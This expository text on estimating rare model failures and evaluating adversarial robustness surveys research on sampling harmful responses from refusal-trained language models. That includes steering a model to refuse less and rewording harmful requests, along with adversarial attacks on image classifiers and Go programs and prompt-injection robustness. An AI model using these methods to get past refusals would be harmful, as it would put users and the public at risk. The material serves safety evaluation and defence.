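The number of dimensions matters more for splitting than for plain sampling. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many values as the handwritten digits in the same study, needed more steps per copy for similar accuracy. With too few steps, the copies stay close to the survivors they came from, which biases the estimate. An estimate of 10⁻²⁰ from splitting is therefore weaker evidence than a 3/n limit, which holds at its stated confidence for any model.

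Webb and colleagues also warn that the method may not suit a defender facing a skilled attacker, because harmful perturbations can have a probability below the threshold, or even zero.

They suggested replacing the random steps with gradient-guided steps to explore the space faster. Wang and colleagues credit Tit and colleagues (2023) with more efficient estimators that use white-box access to the model. More recent gradient-guided methods estimate how often language models produce rare outputs.

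### Random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate how often a small language model would return a particular token. The models always returned their most likely next token, so only the prompt was random. It came from one of eight simple distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters.

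They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) prompts. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 (2¹⁶) times, so plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

Their best methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution q that produces the rare output more often, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of prompt x, the estimate is the average of

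p(x)/q(x) · 1[the model returns the target token]

For example, suppose the output appears only when a prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million does. If q puts the word in half its prompts, each occurrence of the output gets a weight of 1/500,000. If half the prompts produce the output, the weighted average is one in a million, the correct rate. One method uses gradients to find tokens that make the output more likely and samples them more often, treating each position separately. Another takes a random walk through prompts and can find combinations of tokens that together make the output more likely.

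Importance sampling has to find prompts that produce the output, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the bits as random.

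They therefore tried a method that needs no such prompt. It records the vector inside the model just before the output for each of many random prompts and splits each vector into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes the two parts are independent. In their tests, it did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

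That ranking depended on how they scored the methods. Their loss function is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Without it, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining vectors tended to overestimate.

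Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the internal vectors, which have 512 entries. It fits a distribution π to vectors from random prompts and moves each copy x by

x′ = x + h∇log π(x) + √(2h) · ξ

where h sets the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise. The gradient keeps the vectors typical of real prompts, while the rising levels push them towards the target token. During tuning, the best version with unguided steps had about twice the loss of the best gradient-guided version, even with twice as many steps.

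With similar penalties for overestimates and underestimates, their method beat all the earlier ones on two of the three models and tied with vector recombination on the third. With a much heavier penalty for underestimates, vector recombination won because most of its errors were overestimates. A defender worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer that bias. One weakness of the new method is that it measures probability under the fitted distribution π. Parulekar and Liu traced some very low estimates to a poor fit in the tails.

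*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) approximates how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the network, without using any samples. This is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights, but trained networks are harder.

### Random responses

Deployed chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The table compares each model's most likely response to a request with 10,000 randomly sampled responses to the same request.

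| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the language model that judged the responses. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful response even if none did. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

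To avoid drawing 10,000 responses per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They add a vector to the model's internal values to make it refuse less, sample responses from this version, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the estimates matched those from plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internal values, so outside testers usually can't apply it to a commercial chatbot.

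*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and allocates more samples to partial responses that look likely to lead to the rare event. This method resembles multilevel splitting, but uses partial responses instead of perturbations.

### From a small test to a large deployment

If one harmful response would be a disaster, the defender needs to know the chance that any occur during the whole deployment. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million queries. Plain sampling can't rule out such a failure before a large release, because it takes too many queries. To show with 95% confidence that a billion queries have at most a 5% chance of producing any failure, an evaluator would need about 58 billion test queries without one.

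Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from smaller tests instead. They measure the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, which can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for large n

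−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

for some constants C and k, which they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

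Jones and colleagues tested this with queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the test queries. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

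In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes a single forward pass, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query's probability would exceed one half. Angell and colleagues' estimates reduce the computation needed for this more realistic forecast, because they cover any response that the judge considers harmful.

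The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, but did not test the forecasts under such a change.

### What a wrong distribution costs

In many dimensions, a small error in the assumed distribution can make an enormous difference. Suppose an evaluator tests a model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and measures a failure rate of p. In use, the noise has the same standard deviation, but its mean has moved by a distance t. The new failure rate can be as high as

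Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t/σ)

where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

To derive this, we find the failure region that has probability p under the old noise and the highest possible probability under the new noise. This region should contain the perturbations whose probability density increases by the largest factor, which are those furthest in the direction of the shift. The worst region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The boundary is −σΦ⁻¹(p) from the old mean and t closer to the new mean, which gives the formula.

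If every input value shifts by the same small amount, t is that amount times √d. The table gives the highest possible failure rate after such a shift for a model that fails 1.5 times in 100 million under the original noise.

| Shift in each value | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 3 in 10 million | 4.8% |
| 0.02σ | 5 in a million | 98.7% |
| 0.05σ | 0.28% | almost 100% |
| 0.1σ | 50% | almost 100% |

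On a CIFAR-10 image, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each value can thus raise a negligible failure rate to about 50%, but only if the shift points straight at the boundary. With a flat boundary, a shift of the same length in a typical random direction would raise the rate only to about 2.6 in 100 million. Accidental drift is therefore much less dangerous than a shift an attacker chooses.

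Accidental drift is also easy to detect if it stays the same over time. If all 3,072 values shift by 0.1σ in the same direction, their average in a single noise recording will be about 5.5 standard errors from zero. An attacker can choose a different shift for each image, so past recordings may be no help in detecting the attack.

Prompts can be just as sensitive. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the target model's refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. The one-in-a-million figure is uncertain, because even sampling 10,000 responses and finding none harmful would show only that the probability is below about 0.03%. Ordinary sampling matched the high estimates, which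 are easier to check. A test that uses only one wording of each request can therefore badly underestimate the risk from people who ask in their own words.

### Randomised smoothing

The same inequality can protect a model from a worst-case attacker. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs f on them, and returns the most common label.

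Suppose f gives the correct label to a share p_A of all possible noisy copies. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the mean of the noise by ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 length of δ. By the inequality above, f then fails on at most a share

Φ(‖δ‖/σ − Φ⁻¹(p_A))

of the copies. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this share is below one half, which means that ‖δ‖ is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

No perturbation shorter than R can change g's output. The defender gets this worst-case certificate by sampling, without examining the network's internals. The attacker's distribution doesn't matter, because the defender draws the noise from a known distribution. R is also the largest radius that anyone can guarantee from p_A alone, because if the network is a linear classifier, a perturbation just longer than R can change g's output.

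The defender can only estimate p_A. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to set a lower limit, with 99.9% confidence, on that label's probability. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get that label, the lower limit is about 98.9%. With σ = 0.25, this gives R = 0.57.

The number of samples puts a cap on R. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n), by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. For 100,000 copies that is about 1 − 6.9/100,000, and

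R = σΦ⁻¹(0.999931) ≈ 3.8σ

Raising the cap to 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and raising it to 5σ takes about 24 million. The defender can also increase σ, but then f has to recognise noisier images. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, using the best σ they tried for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
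| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These were the first strong certificates for full-size ImageNet images, and later methods have improved on them. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% at a radius of 0.5 by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image. Better classifiers raise p_A but don't change the formula for R or its cap.

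Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, so they certified only 500. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. Labelling an image without certifying it needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

The certificate covers g but not f, so a deployed system has to run the network many times for each image. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so up to ten in 10,000 could be wrong on average. Near the edge of the certified radius, an attacker can make the vote so close that the system often declines to answer. Cohen and colleagues considered using multilevel splitting to estimate p_A more efficiently but decided against it because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee.

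### Where the dimension comes back

The formula for R doesn't contain d, but d returns when the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget. If each of d values can change by ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation can reach ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees robustness only to an ℓ∞ budget of

ε = R/√d

On ImageNet, √d is about 388. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of a third of a colour level in every value, which is too small to record in an image file that stores whole levels. A radius of 3.0 covers about two levels, half the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255. Covering the full budget requires R = 6.1. With 100,000 copies, σ must then be at least 1.6, so typical noise would exceed the full range from black to white. For CIFAR-10's budget of 8/255, R must be 1.74 and σ must be at least 0.46.

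Three papers in 2020 examined whether a different kind of noise could avoid the division by √d. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that certifies an ℓp radius of ε for every possible classifier, with p above 2, must have a variance of at least the order of

d^(1−2/p) · ε² · (1 − γ)/γ²

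in 99% of the input values, where γ is the gap between the scores of the two most likely labels. For an ℓ∞ budget, p is infinite, so the standard deviation has to grow in proportion to ε√d. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise eventually overwhelms the image.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar result for noise drawn independently for each value. The certified ℓp radius for p above 2 shrinks like 1/d^(1/2−1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. No other independent noise improves on Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) works out the best shape of noise for each type of attack and finds a similar limit for methods that use only the labels of noisy copies.

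These results limit certificates that must work for every classifier. They don't show that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks is impossible in high dimensions. For example, a defender who knows that the classifier is linear can calculate its exact ℓ∞ robustness without noise. Exact verification also uses knowledge of the network, but it becomes impractical on large networks, where smoothing is most useful.

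For ℓ2 attacks, the effect of the dimension d on the certified radius depends on how the noise scales with d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a theorem that limits the radius for symmetric noise to 5/√d times a length that the noise rarely exceeds. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has a length of about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit stays at about 5σ as d grows. The limit shrinks only if the length of the noise grows more slowly than √d.

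Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise per pixel. A 224 by 224 image has 16 times as many pixels as a 56 by 56 version of the same picture. Averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of four, so a classifier that averages this way can handle four times the σ and certify four times the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ certificate is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which is also four times as large, so it stays the same at the higher resolution.

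*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) generalizes this idea. The method first projects each image onto a smaller space that keeps the directions in which real images vary most, then adds the noise there. Moving an image in the discarded directions does not change the prediction, so the certified region can extend much further in those directions than an ordinary ℓ2 ball would.

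## False confidence from too narrow a set of attacks

Suppose a defender tests a model on a perturbation set S, while real attackers can use a larger set T that contains S. Every failure in S is also a failure in T, so

robustness on S ≥ robustness on T

The inequality doesn't limit the size of the gap. A model with 47% adversarial robustness on S could have anywhere from 0% to 47% on T.

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) measured the gap for a ResNet-18 they adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the model's accuracy when the attacker can also change the input in other ways.

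| Attacks available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ up to 8/255 (the training set of attacks) | 47.47% |
| The same, plus recolouring | 47.47% |
| The same, plus ℓ∞ up to 12/255 | 28.09% |
| The same, plus ℓ2 up to 1 | 24.94% |
| The same, plus slight warping | 4.38% |
| All of these | 2.48% |

Recolouring does not make the attacker more successful, while warping removes more than 90% of the model's robustness. Nobody could have predicted either result from the 47.47% figure.

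A higher score on a narrow set of attacks does not guarantee a higher score on a wider one. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a network trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 scored 84.99% on those attacks but 0.00% when all the attack types were available. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored only 49.63% on the attacks it was trained against, but kept 25.68% against all of them.

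### Why defenders narrow the set

Defenders usually narrow the set of attacks by testing a single norm, a small radius, a few input values or a list of known attacks. Each of these reduces the computation the search needs.

An evaluator who tests only one norm can use an attack that already works well. Standard PGD changes every input value at each step under an ℓ∞ limit, but only one value per step under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the total size of the changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore had to design a new attack that changes many values at once. Testing simulated fog or snow takes even more work because a gradient attack needs a differentiable program to draw the effect.

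A small radius makes proofs easier and raises the score. Restricting the attacker to a few input values can make it possible to try every allowed version of an image, but it makes the attacker far weaker.

Attacks that work well against one model may be a poor test of another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared six defences for agents trained by reinforcement learning, using 432 versions of one learned attack that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of versions against one defence had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another. Reusing known attacks takes the least effort, but last year's best attacks may be weak against a new model.

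### Training against one type of perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in one simple setting no model can withstand two types of small perturbation at once. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals y, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with a mean of yη and a standard deviation of 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With α = 2 and d = 3,072, η is about 0.036. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every feature by 2η, or 0.072, reverses the sign of the sum's mean, so the classifier is wrong 97.7% of the time. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the sum by only 2, when its typical size is about 111.

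A classifier that uses only the strong feature has the opposite weakness. A shift of 0.072 can't change the feature's sign, but the ℓ1 attacker can use its whole budget to turn +1 into −1. By the theorem, every classifier has an average error rate of at least 50% over the two types of attack with these budgets, which is no better than always giving the same label.

Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are much more complicated than this. They tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8. In the last column of the table, the attacker picks the more harmful attack type for each image.

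| Training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ | Under ℓ1 | Under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Against the worse of the two | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness carried over much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. A network that matched both specialists could score at most 66.2% in the last column. The network trained on both attack types reached 61.1%, so the trade-off was about 5 points, far milder than in the theorem. Most of the loss in robustness came from leaving an attack type out of training.

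The gap was wider for rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 8.9% under these attacks. A network trained on these rotations and shifts scored 82.5% under them, but 0.0% under ℓ∞ attacks. Its average over the two types is 41.3%, but an attacker who can choose the type succeeds on every image. Averaging over attack types therefore hides failures, just as averaging over random perturbations does.

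Testing each attack type separately can also miss combinations. Suppose an attacker uses a share β of one budget and 1 − β of another. If the full budgets would lower a linear classifier's score by A and B, a mixture of two norm-limited attacks lowers it by at most βA + (1 − β)B, which is never more than the larger of A and B. This bound need not hold when one of the attacks is a rotation. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, on their simple data, mixing rotation with ℓ∞ noise can be more effective than either alone, even against a linear classifier.

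### Attacks left out of training

Evaluators can simulate attacks that a defender didn't foresee by leaving some known attacks out of training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) did this with ImageNet-UA in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Using 100 ImageNet classes, they trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks. For networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, the other six served as the unforeseen attacks: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG compression, fog, snow and a kind of striped noise. Random fog and snow hardly affected the classifiers, but optimised versions caused confident mistakes.

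For each attack, Kang and colleagues add up a network's accuracy at six sizes of distortion, then divide by the total for the best networks trained against that attack. A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate as those trained networks. The table gives the scores, with the ℓ∞ budgets in colour levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Mean score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
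| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, best budgets | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4 to 16 levels improves the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but makes the network worse on the unforeseen attacks, so an evaluator who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would pick the wrong network. Training on both norms takes twice the computation of ℓ2 training and gains almost nothing.

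Non-adversarial training can also help. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, raised a standard ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering clean accuracy. That is still less than half the score from ℓ2 training.

The range of distortion sizes tested also matters. An ℓ2-trained network seemed to cope with elastic warping at small sizes, but tests at larger sizes showed that its ℓ2 robustness hadn't carried over. An attacker needs only one attack that works, but the overall score is a mean, so a network can score well while failing badly on one attack.

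Later benchmarks are broader. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 23 types of perturbation, including AutoAttack under three norms, on six datasets, though all of the perturbations are synthetic.

### Go programs and newly trained adversaries

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found a strategy that reliably beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo misjudges the danger to it. The adversary is otherwise weak enough that amateurs can beat it. KataGo lost even though Go should be an easy case for the defender, since the rules specify every move an opponent can make and the best programs play far better than people.

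Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs. The first, which KataGo's developers had already applied, was to add positions from the original attack to its training. The second was to alternate nine rounds of attack and defence. The third was to build a new program around a vision transformer, in case the usual type of network caused the vulnerability. After the first defence, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. After each of the nine rounds in the second, the program could beat the adversary it had just trained against more than 95% of the time.

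They then trained new adversaries against the finished programs. The adversaries could query a program's network but not compute its gradients. The table gives the results by number of visits, a measure of how much the defended program searches before each move. KataGo needs about 64 visits for superhuman play.

| Defended program | New adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gives up the ring and exploits a repetition rule | 91% at 512 visits |
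| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring variant | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring variant | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds | Ring variant, trained from an early adversary | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Ring variant, from the final round | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | Ring variant | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the second adversary's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But most of the successful attacks were variants of the one the defenders already knew about. KataGo's developer made the same point about two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. People find the variants no harder to defend against than the original. Training on many examples of the strategy had not given the program a general defence against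 it.

Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the defences over the nine rounds, which explains the appeal of a fixed list. Yet an outside attacker reached the 81% win rate with less than 5% of the computation used to produce the finished program.

Training against a broader set of attacks can still help. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained language models against an attacker that kept learning, and the models' robustness to held-out prompt injections (malicious instructions in a model's input) rose fairly steadily. Testing on held-out attacks gives better evidence than testing on the training attacks, but weaker evidence than testing with a new attacker trained against the finished model.

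### When robustness carries over

Dai and colleagues look for conditions under which a model that is robust on S will also be robust on T. They split a network into a feature extractor h, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final classifier. The variation of h over a set N is the largest distance between the features of two perturbed versions of an input, averaged over inputs:

V(h, N) = E[ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ], over x₁ and x₂ in N(x)

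where N(x) contains every version of x that the attacker can produce. If the final classifier has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, and the loss one of at most ρ, then

(worst-case loss on T) − (worst-case loss on S) ≤ ρK · V(h, T)

The defender can measure V(h, S) but not V(h, T), because T is unknown. Dai and colleagues therefore need an expansion function s, which increases from s(0) = 0 and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every h that training could produce. If S contains only the clean input, usually no such function exists, because V(h, S) is zero no matter how unstable the features are on other inputs.

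Dai and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an expansion function exists for linear extractors and norm balls. For these extractors, doubling an ℓ2 radius doubles the variation. On CIFAR-10, going from an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 multiplies the variation by at most 3.5, because the ℓ∞ ball fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74. When they measured the same change on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18, they needed a factor of 16 to cover every case. They concede that their bounds can be loose and that an expansion function may not exist for neural networks.

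Penalising variation during training raised the accuracy of the first table's CIFAR-10 network against all the attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 82.83% to 72.91%. Even then, most of its 48.84% accuracy against its own set of attacks didn't carry over to the full set.

### Learning without knowing the set

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) give the learner access to an attacker instead of a description of the perturbation set. In their first model, the learner can submit any classifier and labelled example to a perfect attack procedure, which either returns a perturbation that makes the classifier fail or reports that none exists.

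A simple method cycles through the training examples, updates the classifier after each successful attack, and stops after a full pass with no successful attacks. The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when some classifier in the class is always right. A class of 2³² classifiers has a Littlestone dimension of at most 32, so the best learner needs at most 32 updates, whatever the perturbation set.

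Montasser and colleagues prove that a class is learnable in this model exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Some very simple classes have infinite Littlestone dimension, such as the classifiers that split the real line at one cut-off. An opponent can always choose another point between the cut-offs that are still possible, so the number of mistakes has no limit.

Whoever builds the attack procedure still has to specify the set of attacks it covers, and a perfect procedure is generally too slow to run. With an imperfect procedure, the guarantee covers only future attacks from that same procedure, and only if it doesn't adapt. Montasser and colleagues also consider a learner that updates after every real attack. This can limit the total number of successful attacks, but the defender has to notice each one and be able to tolerate the damage.

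### Do certificates make a system secure?

A certificate rules out every harmful perturbation in its set, but it can give false confidence if the set is too small. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue on several grounds that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

- A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. A smoothed classifier that gives every image the same label, with 75% of the vote, has a certificate of 0.67σ everywhere and is usually wrong. Adversarial examples can have certificates too.
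- Attackers can use a rotation, which the certificate doesn't cover, or a different norm, in which it may cover only much smaller changes.
- Many certificates are too small to exclude changes that people can't see.
- An attacker who sees the certificates learns where not to search.
- Organisations that hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

Cullen and colleagues discuss the opposing view that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They reply that misplaced trust could outweigh the improvement. Their reply is a prediction about how people will use certificates, and they call for research on it.

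Their point about certified adversarial examples is correct but matters less when the attacker's budget is known. Suppose attackers can move an image by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and the model receives an image with a certified radius of 0.57. The original image must lie within that radius, so the model gives both images the same label even if an attack took place. To produce an adversarial example with this certificate, an attacker would have to move the image by at least 0.57. The objection therefore depends on attackers exceeding the assumed budget, which again concerns the choice of attack set.

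A certificate is also useful when we don't know which images attackers have changed. In Cohen and colleagues' smoothing test, 49% of ImageNet images had a correct label and a certificate of radius 0.5. For similar images, accuracy should therefore stay at about 49% or higher under any attack within that radius, including attacks that nobody has invented. Testing against known attacks cannot support such a claim. The claim does not cover attacks outside that radius.

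### Telling a justified limit from a convenient one

Every useful perturbation set has limits, because some changes to an input should change the answer. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a rose hip and four perturbations, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240 colour levels. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave a recognisable rose hip, while the fourth turns it into something else. A model that gave the same answer for every perturbation up to this size would be wrong about the fourth, but a smaller limit would exclude the three harmless changes.

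One proposal is to measure a perturbation by how far it moves the image towards training images of other classes. This rules out changes on the grounds that they alter the right answer, but the measure depends on which training images are available.

Other limits come from the attacker's situation. An image file can't store a colour value of 300, and someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't alter the sky behind it. To check whether a limit is of this kind, the defender can ask whether they would still leave these attacks out if searching took no computation.

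| Limit | Still justified if search were free? |
|---|---|
| Legal moves in Go | Yes, because the rules prevent any others |
| Colour values from 0 to 255 | Yes, because the file format can't store others |
| Changes that preserve the true label | Yes, because other changes should alter the answer |
| Readings from one sensor only | Only if attackers can't reach the other sensors |
| One norm | No, unless something prevents attackers from making other kinds of change |
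| A radius of 2/255 because proofs at 8/255 time out | No |
| Attacks that researchers have already published | No, because attackers can develop new ones |

A defender who claims that attackers are limited to the attacks tested needs evidence, such as a test of whether an outsider can tamper with the other sensors. If attackers are not limited in this way, the result can still be worth reporting, provided the defender states the limit of the test beside the score and tries some attacks just outside it. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network scores 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, but a single ℓ1 test shows that nobody should call it robust without naming the norm.

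## False confidence from too weak a search

Even with the right perturbation set, a defender can overestimate a model's robustness if the attack misses harmful perturbations inside the set. For any attack that stays within the set,

accuracy under attack = adversarial robustness + share of images with a harmful perturbation that the attack missed

The last term can't be negative, so a weak attack can only make the model look better than it is. The defender can't measure this term directly, because that would require knowing about failures the attack didn't find.

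### How a gradient can miss a failure

Suppose an attacker can change one input value by up to 8 levels in either direction. The margin, which is positive when the model is right, stays at 2 for changes from −8 to +5. It then falls by 1 per level, reaching −1 at +8, so the model fails for any change above +7.

The gradient is zero on the flat stretch, so PGD gets stuck there, as it can on the two-neuron network described earlier. A random start lands on that stretch 81% of the time (13 of the 16 levels), and the attack then ends without finding a failure. An attacker who ignored gradients and tried all 17 whole-number changes would find the failure at +8. When harmful perturbations exist but the model's gradients don't lead to them, the problem is called gradient masking.

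A few random restarts get the search out of a flat region when there is only one input value, but they may not when there are many. If the margin stays flat until 20 separate values have all risen by more than 5 levels, a random start lands outside the flat region only about 3 times in 10¹⁵.

Rounding can also hide a nonzero gradient. With two labels and a margin of m, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the wrong label's probability, 1/(1 + e^m). At m = 2 this is 0.12. Multiplying all the model's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it raises the margin to 2,000 and lowers the probability to about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹, which a computer normally rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero,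 and PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant.

### From 42% to zero

One row of *PRBench* shows how misleading a short PGD test can be. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst share of random perturbations. The table compares this network with two others from the same study. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack uses the model's raw scores instead of a log-probability.

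| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | C&W, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.01% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 41.79% | 33.45% | 0.0% | about 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 50.86% | 49.46% | 49.18% | 46.34% |

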